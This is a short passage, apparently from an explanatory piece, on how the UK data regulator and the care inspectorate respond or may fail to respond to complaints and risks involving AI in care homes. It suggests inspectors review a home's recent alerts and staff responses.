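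If she complains to the UK data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), it may not act. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the ICO was threatened with legal action over claims that it had ignored thousands of complaints. Critics compared its new system for sorting complaints to a "digital bin".

The CQC inspects care services, so it could find problems without waiting for a complaint. But in May 2026 it was still working out how AI should affect its inspections and how to respond when AI puts people at risk. An inspector could start by asking a care home to show last month's alerts and what staff did about each one.
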